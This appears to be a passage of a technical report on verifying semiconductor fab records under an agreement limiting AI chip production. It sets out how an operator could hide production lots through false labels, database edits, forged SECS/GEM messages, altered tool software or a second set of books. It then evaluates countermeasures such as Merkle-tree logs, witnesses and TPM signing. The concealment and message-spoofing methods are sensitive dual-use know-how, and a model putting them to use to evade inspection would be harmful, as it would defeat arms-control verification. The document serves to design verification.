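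**Test wafers.** An operator could label a hidden production lot as test wafers. According to Semiconductor Digest's *ISMI targets non-product wafer reduction* (2008), the silicon of test wafers was almost as good as that of production wafers, but fabs handled them manually with minimal tracking, reused them many times and sent some to outside firms for reclaiming. The label would therefore have given a hidden lot a reason to travel by hand and leave the site. The article is old, and it recommended putting a permanent identity code on every test wafer and tracking test wafers with the same software as products. Bosch's 2018 records listed test lots alongside production lots, so tracking has improved in at least some fabs.

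An ordinary test wafer receives one or two films, never 70 printed layers, so a lot that ran the full route would look strange if it were labeled as test wafers. The hidden lots would stand out less if the operator labeled them as engineering lots, since developers do run complete routes. If the hypothetical fab had the same proportion of test and engineering records as Bosch, it would record about 1.3 million test and engineering rows a month, and the hidden lots would increase that number by 1.5%.

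Staff could log a hidden lot's processing as a chamber clean, which would explain why the tool was busy. Kontron AIS's *SEMI E40* explains that a process job can run without any wafers, for example to clean a chamber before the next lot. Staff would still have to suppress the records of the carrier's arrival and the 50 wafer movements, so the records would be incomplete as well as false. The sensor trace would also show the gases and temperatures of the real process. Lithography tools have no process chamber to clean, so staff could not use this label to hide the steps that determine which chip the fab makes.

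The operator needs few accomplices to use a cover product. At the invented fab, a rough guess is 10 to 30 people. They would include the planners who register the product, the process engineers who examine the wafers and will recognise a large chip, and whoever ships the output.

### Editing the databases afterwards

An operator could also record the hidden lots accurately and falsify the entries once the wafers have left the factory. If the agreement permits some AI chips, the hidden lots would look to floor staff like part of the permitted quota. Engineers would have accurate data for as long as they needed it.

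An operator would have to edit records in several systems. The reference layout in *OT Security Guidelines for Semiconductor Device Factories* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, puts production progress in the MES, quality measurements in a statistical control system, and tool diagnostics in a third system. Transport and mask records are often separate again. To change one lot's product name, administrators would have to edit 1,000 rows of lot history. They would also have to change the mask numbers for about 70 lithography passes, in both the mask software and the lithography tools' logs. The statistical control system may also hold measurement limits for each product, and the lot's limits would have to match its new name.

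Deleting the lot would mean removing all 58,000 entries. If the MES numbers lots and jobs in sequence, deleting the hidden lots would leave gaps of 20 lot numbers and 20,000 process-job numbers each month. To avoid the gaps, the operator could assign the hidden lots a separate range of numbers in advance, or renumber everything that came later, which would mean altering the records of legitimate lots too.

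Editing the records works only if inspectors collect them after the hidden lots are finished. Each lot takes two and a half months to make, and the operator needs a true record of it throughout. If inspectors copied the MES every month, each hidden lot would appear under its real name in at least two copies before the operator could safely change the record.

Five to ten people might be enough to falsify the records, since each system needs at least one cooperative administrator. Each of them would know exactly what they had changed, and they might not all be employees. METI lists an outside system-service company among the partners for the fab's central software, and a contractor's staff may be harder for the operator to control. METI also lists remote monitoring and maintenance data among the services outside the factory, and toolmakers take part in those services. A toolmaker that had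 received a tool's data before the operator edited it would have a copy that the operator could not alter.

Editing records compromises their integrity, and deleting them also makes the set incomplete. Either may leave traces in backups, the database's internal log of changes and copies held elsewhere.

If inspectors found inconsistent records, the operator could also easily blame hackers. Industry speakers quoted in SEMI's *Breaking Point* (2026) described compromised supplier accounts that let intruders into fab systems, and remote maintenance links that accidentally exposed tools. They also warned about unauthorised manipulation of recipes, tool data and engineering logs. METI's list of five types of attacker ranges from lone hackers to governments but does not include the factory's owner.

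### Forged messages

Inspectors who distrust the databases might ask for the messages that tools send to the factory software. A copy taken directly from the network would reveal later edits to the lot history. But SECS/GEM has no built-in way to prove who sent a message. The tools and the software exchange no passwords or certificates and do not encrypt the contents.

Laghari, Manickam and colleagues (2021), in *Cyberattacks and Vociferous Implications on SECS/GEM Communications in Industry 4.0 Ecosystem*, tested what an intruder could do with this weakness. They connected three ordinary computers through a network switch. One ran a Python program that imitated the factory software, another ran a program that imitated a tool, and the third captured messages passing between the other two, changed them and sent them on.

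Laghari and colleagues tried three attacks, each in two versions. The attacks rely on the ten-byte header at the start of every message. One byte gives the message type, and four others hold a transaction number that rises by one with each exchange, so anyone who has seen one message can guess the next valid number.

- **Denial of service.** When a connection is quiet, the two sides exchange test messages to check that it still works. The attacker copied one of these, changed the type code to the one that ends a connection at once, raised the transaction number by one and sent the result. The tool disconnected without asking for confirmation. In the other version, the attacker forged a reset of the underlying network connection. The attacker then connected to the tool and held the line open. SECS/GEM allows only one connection at a time, so the real factory software could not get back in.
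- **Replay.** The attacker captured a genuine message and sent it again with a new transaction number. Laghari and colleagues did this with control messages, which manage the connection, and with data messages, which carry the factory's information.
- **False data.** The attacker sent control and data messages with invented contents, and the receiver processed them as genuine.

All six versions succeeded every time. The number of attempts for each is 20 in the results table but 30 in the text. The difference matters little, because the programs had no check that could reject a well-formed forgery.

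The experiments show that a saved SECS/GEM message proves only that some device on the network sent it. The "tool" in the experiments was a short program on an ordinary PC. An operator could run a similar program in a real fab to report that a tool was working on declared lots while the real tool, offline, processed hidden ones. Laghari and colleagues also captured 20 hours of traffic between factory software and a machine at an unnamed working plant. They describe such traffic as unencrypted and unauthenticated, so the weakness is not confined to their test programs.

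However, the tests involved no real tool or MES. A real tool may refuse a command that does not fit its current state, and factory software checks an arriving carrier against the one it expects. The attacker also started on the same network as its targets, whereas METI's layout divides a factory into zones, with firewalls between the production systems and the outside. Those firewalls would hinder an outsider but not an operator, which owns the network.

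Laghari and colleagues sent individual forged messages and did not try to build a consistent false history either. For that, an operator would need 58 matching entries for each step. They point out that after the forged disconnection, the factory software's records would show that it had never sent the command. In a treaty inspection, the operator also controls those records and could change them to match.

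A SEMI task force is working to secure the connections that carry SECS/GEM messages, according to Fahad Golra of Agileo Automation, which supplies software for tools. The separate interface that fabs use for bulk sensor data already has a standard that requires programs to identify themselves before collecting any. That check protects the tool from unauthorised readers, but the tool would have to sign its messages to show an inspector where they came from.

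### Altered tool software

An operator that changes the software inside a tool can falsify records at their source. A lithography tool could report mask M2203 whenever it loaded M4471, or leave some exposures out of its log. The MES, the mask software and any copy of the network traffic would all receive the same false report, so they would agree with each other. The records would not be truthful, but a check for later changes would find none.

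The difficulty of falsifying records by altering tool software depends on how many kinds of tool the operator has to change. Fuchigami and Dunne, in *New SEMI Cybersecurity Standards Address the Challenges of Diverse Computing Devices*, note that a factory's computing devices come from several suppliers and run different operating systems, from mainstream ones to niche industrial controllers. A change that worked on one maker's etching tool would not work on another's, so the operator would need engineers who understood each system, and perhaps help from someone at the toolmaker. To falsify only the mask record, the operator would have to alter just the lithography tools and the few other machines that read mask codes, but putting a false label on the mask's pod would be simpler and would leave the software untouched.

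Altered software may also spoil the chips. Golra warns that a patch harmless in an office can affect a production tool's timing or process stability. But the speakers in SEMI's account describe tools that stay in service for decades with operating systems nobody can update, which suggests that some fabs would struggle to prove their own software is genuine.

Altering a tool's software would leave traces, including a mismatch with the toolmaker's approved version and a service visit or remote session at the time of the change. Golra wants fabs to routinely record installed software, configuration changes and maintenance history for ordinary security. A visiting engineer from the toolmaker might also notice the alteration, or might unknowingly remove it by reinstalling the software.

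### A second set of books

The methods so far all falsify or omit entries in systems that the operator uses to run the fab. The operator could avoid this by keeping the true records in the MES and creating a separate, falsified copy for inspectors.

Every night, a program could copy the day's records and leave out the hidden lots. In the invented fab, it would have to drop about 39,000 of the nearly four million daily entries. The program would also show the tools as idle while they processed hidden lots and renumber the jobs to close any gaps. Renumbering would be dangerous in the live MES, because staff and tools depend on the job numbers, but nobody depends on the copy. Once the program worked, hiding 40 lots a month would take little more effort than hiding 20. If the program renamed the hidden lots instead of dropping them, the tool times in the copy would need no correction.

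An operator could use a program to write a second, false set of production records. This copy could pass an integrity test because nobody would alter it after the program wrote it. It would be incomplete if the program left out lots, and untruthful if the program renamed lots or showed busy tools as idle.

An operator who gave inspectors a false copy of the records could be caught on the factory floor, which would hold about 50 hidden lots at any moment. If an inspector chose the carrier of a hidden lot and asked a technician to look it up, the terminal would show the true record from the manufacturing execution system (MES), but the lot would be missing from the inspector's copy. To prevent this, the operator would have to connect the terminals to the false copy during visits or move the 50 carriers out of sight, and either would disrupt production.

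Business records would also have to agree with the falsified production records, including records of buying the 500 blank wafers a month that the hidden lots need. METI's layout puts the supply-chain and customer systems, which sales, procurement and accounting staff use, in a different zone from the production systems.

Only a few programmers need to write and maintain the false copy, but everyone who shows records to inspectors or answers their questions has to tell the same story. Employee interviews, which Scher and Thiergart also propose, would be difficult for a technician who used the true system every day and had only been told about the false one. Besides employees' mistakes, the evidence of the falsification would be the program that produces the false copy, the second database and any copy of the true data outside the operator's control.

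### Comparing the methods

The numbers of people in the table are rough guesses for the invented fab.

| Method | Other records that must match | People who must cooperate | Property that fails | Trace that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools offline for the whole route | Tool logs, maintenance records | Dozens, on every shift | Completeness | Offline periods, tools' own logs |
| False description | Product declaration, mask labels, sales or scrap records | 10 to 30 | Truthfulness | Pattern on masks and wafers, chips with no buyer |
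| Editing afterwards | Lot history, transport, mask, quality and tool databases | 5 to 10 administrators | Integrity, and completeness after a deletion | Backups, earlier copies, gaps in numbering |
| Forged messages | Tool logs, and every other entry for the same step | A few programmers and network staff | Truthfulness | Tools' own logs, sensor traces |
| Altered tool software | Records from tools the operator has not altered | A few engineers for each kind of tool | Truthfulness | Unapproved software, service records |
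| Second set of books | Terminals on the floor, business records | A few programmers, plus everyone who meets inspectors | Completeness or truthfulness | The true database, carriers missing from the copy |

To hide 20 lots a month, the operator's best choice is probably to record them under a cover product and book them as scrap or engineering work. It would have to invent a product code and a reason for the wafers to disappear, but could leave the rest of the records alone. Leaving the lots out of the records becomes attractive when the cover story is hard to sustain, for example if inspectors examine the masks of every declared product.

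The operator also has to consider which accomplices it cannot do without. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, suggests a way to work this out. It gives a score of 10 to the threat when everyone in a group colludes, then removes one member at a time. For a malicious circuit hidden in a chip, the score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer, so the designer contributes more to the threat. The scores are judgements, and only their order is meaningful. The white paper applies them to hidden circuits and design theft and does not discuss production records.

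The same exercise is useful for a mislabelled run. The operator needs a planner to register the cover product, because otherwise the lots have no route and cannot start. It also needs the process engineers to stay silent, or somebody will report that wafers supposed to carry several hundred small chips have 60 large ones. It does not need the wafer-test staff if it sends the wafers to another site, and it does not need the transport staff, because their log need not name the product.

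In Rekhi and colleagues' cases, more colluders make the threat more severe. But for an operator hiding production, each additional accomplice is also a possible informant. If each has an independent 1% chance a year of telling an inspector, an operator with 40 accomplices, enough to run tools offline on every shift, has about a 33% chance of being reported within a year. With ten, enough to edit the databases or maintain a small cover product, the chance is just under 10%.

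## Making stored records show any later change

An operator needs only five to ten administrators to edit its databases after the wafers have left. Inspectors can catch the edit by comparing the records with something older that they hold out of the operator's reach. A full monthly copy would work, but the operator would probably refuse to hand one over because lot histories contain recipe names and customers' products. Inspectors could instead hold a commitment, a 32-byte fingerprint that reveals almost nothing about the records but stops matching them if anybody changes a single character.

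### Hash functions and hash chains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash or fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 returns 32 bytes whether the input is one 215-byte record or the invented fab's whole monthly lot history of 430 megabytes. The same input always gives the same hash, and even a small change to the input gives an unrelated one. Nobody has found a practical way to construct two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. An inspector who holds a file's hash can therefore ask for the file months later, hash it, and check whether it has changed.

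With a single hash for the month, the inspector would need the whole file to check one line. A hash chain takes the records one at a time:

C_i = H(C_{i−1} ‖ X_i)

Here X_i is the i-th record, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Each fingerprint is computed from one record and the previous fingerprint, so the last one depends on every record and on their order. If an administrator changes the mask number in record 500,000 of two million, that record's fingerprint changes, and so do the 1.5 million after it.

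The administrator can recompute the fingerprints on a laptop in a few seconds. The new chain is as consistent as the old one, so only someone who kept one of the old fingerprints can tell that it is new.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a method meant to protect the log of a machine that an attacker might capture, such as an electronic wallet that only occasionally contacts its bank. The machine adds a code to each entry, computed from the chain and a secret key. It then replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old one. Because nobody can run a hash function backwards, an attacker who captures the machine after entry 1,000 cannot use the key stored there to forge the first 1,000 codes. A trusted computer elsewhere, which knows the first key, can recompute all the later ones and check the log.

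In a treaty inspection, the potential attacker is the operator, who controls the machine from the first entry. The operator could note down the first key, derive all the others from it, and rewrite any entry with a valid code. Schneier and Kelsey state that nothing protects entries that a machine writes after an attacker controls it. Their method of linking separate logs is more useful here. Two machines exchange their latest fingerprints, and each writes the other's into its own chain. If fabs in rival countries did this, an operator could not change earlier entries without contradicting a log in a country that had no wish to help.

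In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach assume from the start that the party writing the log can't be trusted, which fits a fab better. Independent auditors demand proofs from that party that a given record is in the log and that the current log extends an earlier one without changing it. With a hash chain, either proof has to include every entry added since that record or earlier log, which averages about 40 million hashes for a log of 80 million events. Crosby and Wallach replaced the chain with a tree, and their proofs for the same log took about 3 kilobytes.

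### Proving that a record is in the log

In a Merkle tree, software hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of web certificates, defines a record's hash as H(0 ‖ record) and the hash of a pair as H(1 ‖ left ‖ right). The leading 0 or 1 stops anybody from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. If the number of records is not a power of two, the left branch holds the largest power of two that is smaller than the total.

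The tree below has seven records, X0 to X6. Each hash is labelled with the range of records it covers.

```
                  F0–6  (root)
                /             \
           F0–3                F4–6
          /    \              /    \
      F0–1      F2–3      F4–5      F6
      /  \      /  \      /  \       |
    F0    F1  F2    F3  F4    F5     |
    |     |   |     |   |     |      |
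    X0    X1  X2    X3  X4    X5     X6
```

Suppose an inspector received the root, F0–6, last month and now asks for record X3. The operator sends X3 and the hashes F2, F0–1 and F4–6. The inspector hashes X3, combines the result with each of those hashes in turn, and checks whether the final hash matches the root.

1. Hash the record: F3 = H(0 ‖ X3).
2. Combine it with its neighbour: F2–3 = H(1 ‖ F2 ‖ F3).
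3. Combine the result with the next branch: F0–3 = H(1 ‖ F0–1 ‖ F2–3).
4. Combine that with the right half: F0–6 = H(1 ‖ F0–3 ‖ F4–6).

If the answer equals last month's root, the log contained X3 at that time, in that position and in exactly that form. If the operator has altered X3, the answer will differ. The operator could try to compensate by supplying false values for the three hashes, but nobody knows how to find false values that lead to a root the operator has already handed over.

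This is an inclusion proof, and it grows very slowly with the log because each extra level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. The invented fab writes 2 million lot-step records a month, which fit in a tree of 21 levels. A proof therefore needs at most 21 hashes of 32 bytes, or 672 bytes. With a hash chain, a proof would average about a million hashes, or 32 megabytes. If the fab logged all 58 entries that each lot-step creates, about 116 million a month, the inclusion proof would grow to 27 hashes.

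An inclusion proof cannot show that the operator has handed over every record that matches a question. An inspector might ask for all the month's lithography passes and receive 139,000 of 140,000, each with a valid proof. Crosby and Wallach also have a method for detecting such omissions. The software marks each lithography record and every branch of the tree that contains one, and each hash covers the marks as well. The operator may then give only the hash of any unmarked branch, and the inspector checks that none of the omitted branches is marked. The same method would let a fab discard bulky sensor traces after an agreed period and prove that it had discarded nothing else. But the operator's own software sets the marks, so the method would not reveal a lithography pass that was logged as something else.

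### Proving that the log has only grown

The inspector also needs to know that each new root extends the last one. Suppose the operator handed over the root H(1 ‖ F0–1 ‖ F2) when the log had three records, X0 to X2. The log now has seven records and the root F0–6. To prove that the first three are unchanged, the operator sends four hashes: F2, F3, F0–1 and F4–6.

1. The inspector computes H(1 ‖ F0–1 ‖ F2) and checks that it equals the old root. The hashes F0–1 and F2 must therefore be the genuine ones for the first three records.
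2. Using the same F2, the inspector computes F2–3 = H(1 ‖ F2 ‖ F3).
3. Using the same F0–1, the inspector computes F0–3 = H(1 ‖ F0–1 ‖ F2–3).
4. The inspector computes F0–6 = H(1 ‖ F0–3 ‖ F4–6) and checks that it equals the new root.

Both roots depend on the same F0–1 and F2, so the inspector can tell that both logs begin with the same three records without seeing any of the seven records. When the invented fab's log grows from 2 million records to 4 million, this append-only proof needs at most 23 hashes, or 736 bytes.

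The computing load is small. Crosby and Wallach's prototype logged 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and the invented fab would produce only about 45 a second even if it logged all 58 entries for every lot-step. Checking the log needs more care. Crosby and Wallach note that if the party writing the log knows nobody will check a particular fingerprint, it can tamper freely with whatever that fingerprint covers. Auditors can therefore check only some of the fingerprints, provided every one has some chance of being checked.

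With an append-only log, even an honest fab cannot overwrite its mistakes. An engineer who typed the wrong start time has to add a second record that corrects the first. Inspectors would see both records and could ask about the correction.

### How the web's certificate logs work

Certificate Transparency has used Merkle trees in this way since 2013. A browser trusts a website because an organisation called a certificate authority has issued the site a certificate. A careless or hacked authority might issue a thief a certificate for a bank's address. The system makes such a certificate visible, though it cannot prevent its issue. Authorities submit new certificates to public logs, and each log's operator returns a signed timestamp. Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy asks for timestamps from several logs run by at least two different operators. Website owners, or services that work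 for them, search the logs for certificates the owners never ordered.

In the original design, the timestamp was only a promise to add the certificate to the tree, usually within 24 hours. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, explains why Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, gave up that design. Several important logs had missed the deadline, and browsers can stop trusting a log that misses it. Let's Encrypt was also paying nearly a million dollars a year to run its logs, mostly because it kept them in relational databases. It planned to close its last old-style logs in February 2026, and its page *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only the newer kind.

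The newer logs store the tree as fixed files of 256 entries, which anyone can download from ordinary cloud storage and use to assemble the proofs themselves. The log's operator returns the timestamp only after the certificate is in the tree, so the timestamp is no longer a promise to add the certificate later. Feisty Duck, which publishes a newsletter on web security, reports that one such log costs about $10,000 a year to run. A fab's log would be far smaller. Six months of one old Let's Encrypt log fill 7 to 10 terabytes, according to Aas, while six months of the invented fab's lot histories would fill about 2.6 gigabytes.

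Public logs are easier to enforce for web certificates than for chip production records. Browsers reject certificates without a log's timestamp, so an authority can't sell certificates it hasn't logged, but the buyer of a hidden AI chip is an accomplice who will never ask for a timestamp. Each website owner also knows which of its certificates are genuine, whereas nobody outside a fab knows which lots should be in its log.

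### Different logs for different inspectors

An operator could also keep two logs. Suppose governments A and B inspect the invented fab separately. The log for A records the 20 hidden lots as engineering work, and the log for B records them as scrap. Each log is internally consistent, so both governments receive valid inclusion and append-only proofs. The operator can tailor each log to what that government can check. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest certificate log operator could do the same, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted party.

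If A and B compared roots, they would notice the mismatch at once. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors share the fingerprints they receive with one another, or that the log's operator publish them where everyone sees the same one. But inspectors from rival governments may not share fingerprints reliably, and engineers have since built a more systematic check.

The check relies on witnesses, which are outside servers that sign roots. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda uses them for a public directory of encryption keys. The directory sends its new root to each witness, with an append-only proof from the last root that witness signed. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new root and stores it in place of the old one, so it keeps only one root. Users accept a root only if at least two of the three witnesses have signed it. Collecting the signatures adds less than a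 second.

The number of required signatures determines how many dishonest witnesses an operator would need to keep two logs. Each log needs a full set of signatures, and an honest witness will sign only one of the two. Any two groups of q witnesses chosen from n have at least 2q − n members in common. If two of three witnesses must sign, the groups share at least one, so the operator needs only one dishonest witness. Valsorda runs one of the three himself, which does no harm in a service whose owner wants to stay honest, but under a treaty the operator's own witness could sign both logs. If seven of ten must sign, the groups share at least four, so the operator would need four dishonest witnesses. The system would also keep working if three witnesses refused to sign.

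Each party to an agreement could run a witness but would learn little from it, because a witness receives only a root, the number of records and a proof made of hashes. A witness therefore cannot check whether the records are true. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, from a Google team that builds such systems, gives the example of a firmware log, where a witness could not tell whether an entry described legitimate firmware. Likewise, a witness to a fab's log could not detect an AI chip lot falsely labeled as smartphone chips.

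Witnesses can also date their signatures, which would give inspectors an outside check on the fab's time server. If a witness signed a root at 14:00 by its own clock, the records under that root existed by then, though the operator could have written them long before.

The existing witness networks are young. Transparency.dev says trusted custodians hold 15 of its purpose-built devices, but its own team is behind all of them, and it wants more independent organisations to join. Its page about its own servers describes the production witness as still in preparation. The parties to an agreement would probably have to set up their own witness network.

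### How often the fingerprint has to leave the fab

The operator can rewrite any record until a fingerprint covering it leaves the building. Schneier and Kelsey describe the interval between reports as a "knob" that the designer sets according to how soon an attacker might strike. In a fab whose operator may be cheating from the start, the interval determines how much the operator can know before it has to commit to one version of events.

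| Time between fingerprints | Declared lot-steps still open to rewriting | Hidden lot-steps in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 2 million | 20,000 |
| One day | 67,000 | 670 |
| One hour | 2,800 | 28 |
| One minute | 46 | Fewer than one |

Even monthly fingerprints, like monthly copies of the MES, would expose an operator that records hidden lots accurately and edits the records later. To avoid this, the operator would have to falsify the log before each fingerprint and keep the true data elsewhere for its engineers.

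Shorter intervals between fingerprints give the operator less time to see how production turns out before it falsifies the records. If fingerprints are taken monthly, the operator can wait until it knows which tools broke down and which declared lots had trouble or ended as scrap, then fit the hidden lots into those gaps. For example, it could record a hidden lithography pass as rework on a declared lot that really did need rework that day. With hourly fingerprints, it has to choose a false explanation within the hour, before it knows whether the declared lot will be scrapped. It would also have to falsify up to 1,600 entries every hour across several systems, which would require a program rather than administrators.

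The order of events matters as much as the interval. If the operator sends its fingerprint before the inspectors draw 100 lots at random, it must already have made every lot look right. An operator that knows the selection before sending the fingerprint has to do this only for those 100.

Valsorda's directory can produce a new root every second, fast enough for the invented fab, which completes a lot-step every 1.3 seconds. But a root is normally sent with the number of records it covers, so frequent roots would show outsiders how busy the fab was from minute to minute. The operator could conceal this by adding dummy records at a steady rate. Some records also arrive late, such as the messages a tool stores while its connection is down. An hourly or daily interval between roots would allow for most of these delays and still give the operator little time to see how events turn out before committing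 to its records.

An agreement would also need a rule for fingerprints that fail to arrive. With the old certificate logs, browsers could distrust a log that missed its deadline. Without a similar rule, an operator that needed more time could blame the network for the delay.

Even fingerprints taken every minute would not reveal that a factory was keeping a second set of records. Crosby and Wallach say that whoever supplies the records could insert garbage. Their system guarantees only that a record already in the log cannot disappear or change unnoticed.

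### A published fingerprint of TSMC's chip records

The blogger nacicankaya proposes that TSMC put its records of chip identity numbers into a Merkle tree now, without waiting for a treaty, and publish the new root each time it adds a batch. The numbers would stay private, though TSMC could show them to cleared inspectors later. The immediate purpose is to protect evidence of smuggling. In December 2025 American authorities shut down a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to China. An insider helping such a network could delete diverted chips from the production database, but any root published before the deletion would expose it.

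Part of the evidence is the identity number stored in fuses on the chip itself. An inspector can read it through the test pins on the circuit board with a standard adapter, without opening the package. A thief could corrupt the number by blowing more of the fuses, but would have to open the package and rebuild the circuitry on the bare chip to change it to a chosen number.

nacicankaya says that the commitment "costs practically nothing", and for the computing that is right. If the archive held 10 million chips, a laptop could build the tree in under a minute, and an inclusion proof would take 24 hashes. Looking after the archive is harder. TSMC would have to preserve every record exactly as it was when hashed, through every later change of database. Valsorda warns about the same thing in his directory, where losing an original entry would look identical to hiding it. Two smaller points need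 attention as well. Identity numbers follow a regular pattern, so anyone who received a hash of one in a proof could try likely numbers until one matched, unless TSMC added a random string to each record first. The proposal would also keep the size of each batch secret, but the standard append-only proof requires the size of the log before and after, so TSMC would have to give up the secrecy or pad the batches.

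TSMC might have commercial reasons to agree. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) reports a talk by Prabhu Jayanna of the chip designer AMD, who wants every major manufacturing step to leave an immutable record that outside auditors can examine.

If the first record is false, the root only preserves the falsehood. In a footnote, nacicankaya calls this threat "somewhat contrived", because somebody would have had to make unregistered chips before governments had much reason to want them, and to press TSMC into going along without any outsider or whistleblower noticing.

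For chips that TSMC has already made, the reply is persuasive. TSMC wrote those records to track its own yields and faults, when no agreement gave it a motive to leave chips out. Schneier and Kelsey designed for this situation, in which a machine is trustworthy at first and an attacker captures it later. A root published today would expose any later change to the older records, even if a government took control of the company next year.

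The reply does not hold for a fab whose state already wants to cheat. Once an agreement limits AI chips, the state has a motive to falsify records when they are written, and it needs to pressure only its own fab. Records of the invented fab's 15,000 hidden chips a month would never enter the archive, yet every published root would be valid and every inclusion proof for a declared chip would succeed. Whistleblowers remain a real but not overwhelming risk to such a state. On the earlier assumptions, a cover product with 10 to 30 accomplices has a 10% to 26% chance of exposure in a year.

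A root could still help if inspectors found a hidden chip. They would ask the fab for an inclusion proof of the chip's number under the root for the month in which the chip was supposedly made. If the number was not in that month's tree, the fab could not add it afterwards, and it could not blame a lost file without admitting that its archive was incomplete. But inspectors first have to find the chip, and the operator will have sent it to a data centre that it also hopes to keep secret. The operator could burn numbers copied from declared chips into the hidden ones. The copied numbers would pass the check, and inspectors would notice only if they found the same number on two chips.

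## Capturing records before the operator can alter them

Even if the operator sends witnesses a fingerprint every minute, the fingerprint covers only what the operator's own computers have written. Inspectors could trust the records more if something outside the operator's control captured them while they were still inside the tool or on its cable. A security chip in the tool could sign each entry, or the tool could sign the messages it sends to the factory software. Inspectors could attach a sealed recorder to the tool's data link, and toolmakers could keep the data they already receive through remote service. Researchers published a detailed design in 2010 for signing records inside a fab, but it works only if the fab's owner is honest.

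### A security chip in the tool

A digital signature is a code that a computer calculates from some data and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the data and that nobody has changed it since, but cannot use the public key to produce new signatures. Whoever copies the private key can sign anything, so many ordinary PCs contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that keeps a private key inside it and signs on request.

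A TPM also has registers, small stores whose contents software cannot set directly. Software can only submit data, which the chip hashes together with the register's old value to produce the new one, as in a hash chain. If the first data submitted is a hash of the program about to run, a signed register value identifies the program as well as the data it recorded.

In the earlier lithography example, tool LT07 would add the carrier's arrival, the mask movement, the state changes and the wafer movements to a register, and the chip would sign the result once per job. If the invented fab had 500 tools, as Bosch's plant did, each would sign about 135 times a day. An administrator who later changed the mask number in the tool's log could not produce a matching signature.

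### The *Fab Forensics* design

In *Fab Forensics* (2010), Bloom, Narahari and Simha propose putting trusted platform modules (TPMs) in the computers that turn a chip design into photomasks. A design company sends the fab a file containing the geometry of every layer. Fab staff edit it, for example to widen lines too narrow for their tools to print, then convert it to the format that mask printers use and print the masks. A dishonest employee could insert a malicious circuit at any of these stages, or copy the design for counterfeiters. Bloom and colleagues want every chip to carry a fingerprint of what the fab did to its design.

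1. The design company encrypts the file with the public key of the fab's editing workstation, and the workstation's TPM decrypts it. A special processor instruction hashes the logging program, stores the hash in a register and starts the program, which then adds a hash of the design.
2. The program logs each edit with the employee's login, the workstation and the time. When the employee saves the work, the TPM adds the log to the register and signs the result. The workstation sends the log and signature to the design company, which has the original design and the published hash of the logging program, so it can repeat the calculation and compare.
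3. A second workstation converts the file for the mask printer. Its TPM starts a register with the hash of its own logging program and adds the signed value from the editing stage. The program calculates a digest, a short summary of the shapes on the masks, and the TPM adds and signs that too.
4. The mask printer checks the signature, adds a serial number for the production run from a pool assigned to the fab, and has its own TPM sign the result. The design company again receives a copy.
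5. The printer puts the fingerprint on the masks, so every chip that the fab makes with them carries it.

Bloom and colleagues propose two ways to put the fingerprint on the chip. The masks can draw it in unused areas, where an investigator can read it by imaging. Or the designer can include a small read-only memory whose wires have deliberate gaps. The mask closes the gap wherever the fingerprint has a 1, and an investigator reads the memory through one of the chip's pins.

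A 256-bit fingerprint of a log shows only that the log changed. To trace the change, the chip also has to carry the login (16 bits), the workstation (8 bits) and the time (32 bits), which brings the total to 312 bits per log. Bloom and colleagues estimate that three logs would take 936 transistors per mask, not counting the circuitry that reads them. With 70 masks that is about 65,500 transistors, which is negligible on an AI chip with tens of billions. They did not build the system, and they leave open how much time and money it would take to run.

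### What fails when the owner is the adversary

Bloom and colleagues assume that the owner is honest because of its legal and financial obligations to its customers. Their attacker is an employee who can load software but cannot open a computer's case. An operator hiding a production run could open every case, and Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that TPMs were not designed to resist physical attack.

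The operator may be able to hide edits without opening anything, because in this design the fab supplies the hash of its own logging program. The operator could write a program that omits certain edits and publish that program's hash as the genuine one, and every signature would still pass the check.

The scheme also relies on the design company as auditor. Only that company receives the logs, and it has to keep them for as long as anyone might want to check a chip. In an undeclared run, the design company may be working with the fab, and nobody else would have a copy.

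Logging also stops once the masks exist, so the fingerprint doesn't show how many wafers the fab printed with them. If an agreement permitted some AI chips, the operator could use the declared masks on 20 extra lots, and the extra chips would carry the same fingerprint and serial number as the declared ones. Bloom and colleagues expect overproduction to appear as repeated or out-of-range serial numbers, but that would happen only if the fab made new masks for the extra wafers.

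Part of the scheme would still be useful if inspectors took the design company's place in it. They could require every mask printer to send them its signed fingerprint and digest, and keep a register of both. A chip found in a data centre with an unregistered fingerprint could not have come from declared masks. The operator could copy a registered fingerprint from a smartphone chip, just as it could copy an identity number, but the digest registered with it would match the smartphone chip's shapes, so inspectors could find the mismatch by imaging the chip. The digest would have to tolerate small differences between a mask and the printed circuit, and Bloom and colleagues list the choice of digest as an open question.

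### Signed messages between the tool and the factory software

The forged messages in the earlier experiments worked because nothing in a SECS/GEM message proves who sent it. In a later paper, *Secured SECS/GEM* (2021), Jaisan, Manickam and colleagues from the same research team encrypt each message's contents with AES-GCM, a standard method that also produces a 16-byte authentication tag. The tool and the factory software share a 256-bit secret key in advance. For each message, the sender generates a new 16-byte random number, encrypts the contents, and sends the random number, the encrypted contents and the tag. The receiver recalculates the tag with the same key and discards the message if the two tags differ.

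Jaisan and colleagues tested this on two ordinary PCs, one simulating the factory software and the other simulating a tool. The PCs exchanged more than 1,000 messages.

| Mean processing time, milliseconds | Standard SECS/GEM | With AES-GCM | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory software sends a message | 0.894 | 1.555 | 0.661 |
| Tool receives it | 0.025 | 0.397 | 0.372 |
| Tool sends its reply | 0.526 | 1.468 | 0.942 |
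| Factory software receives the reply | 0.022 | 0.404 | 0.382 |

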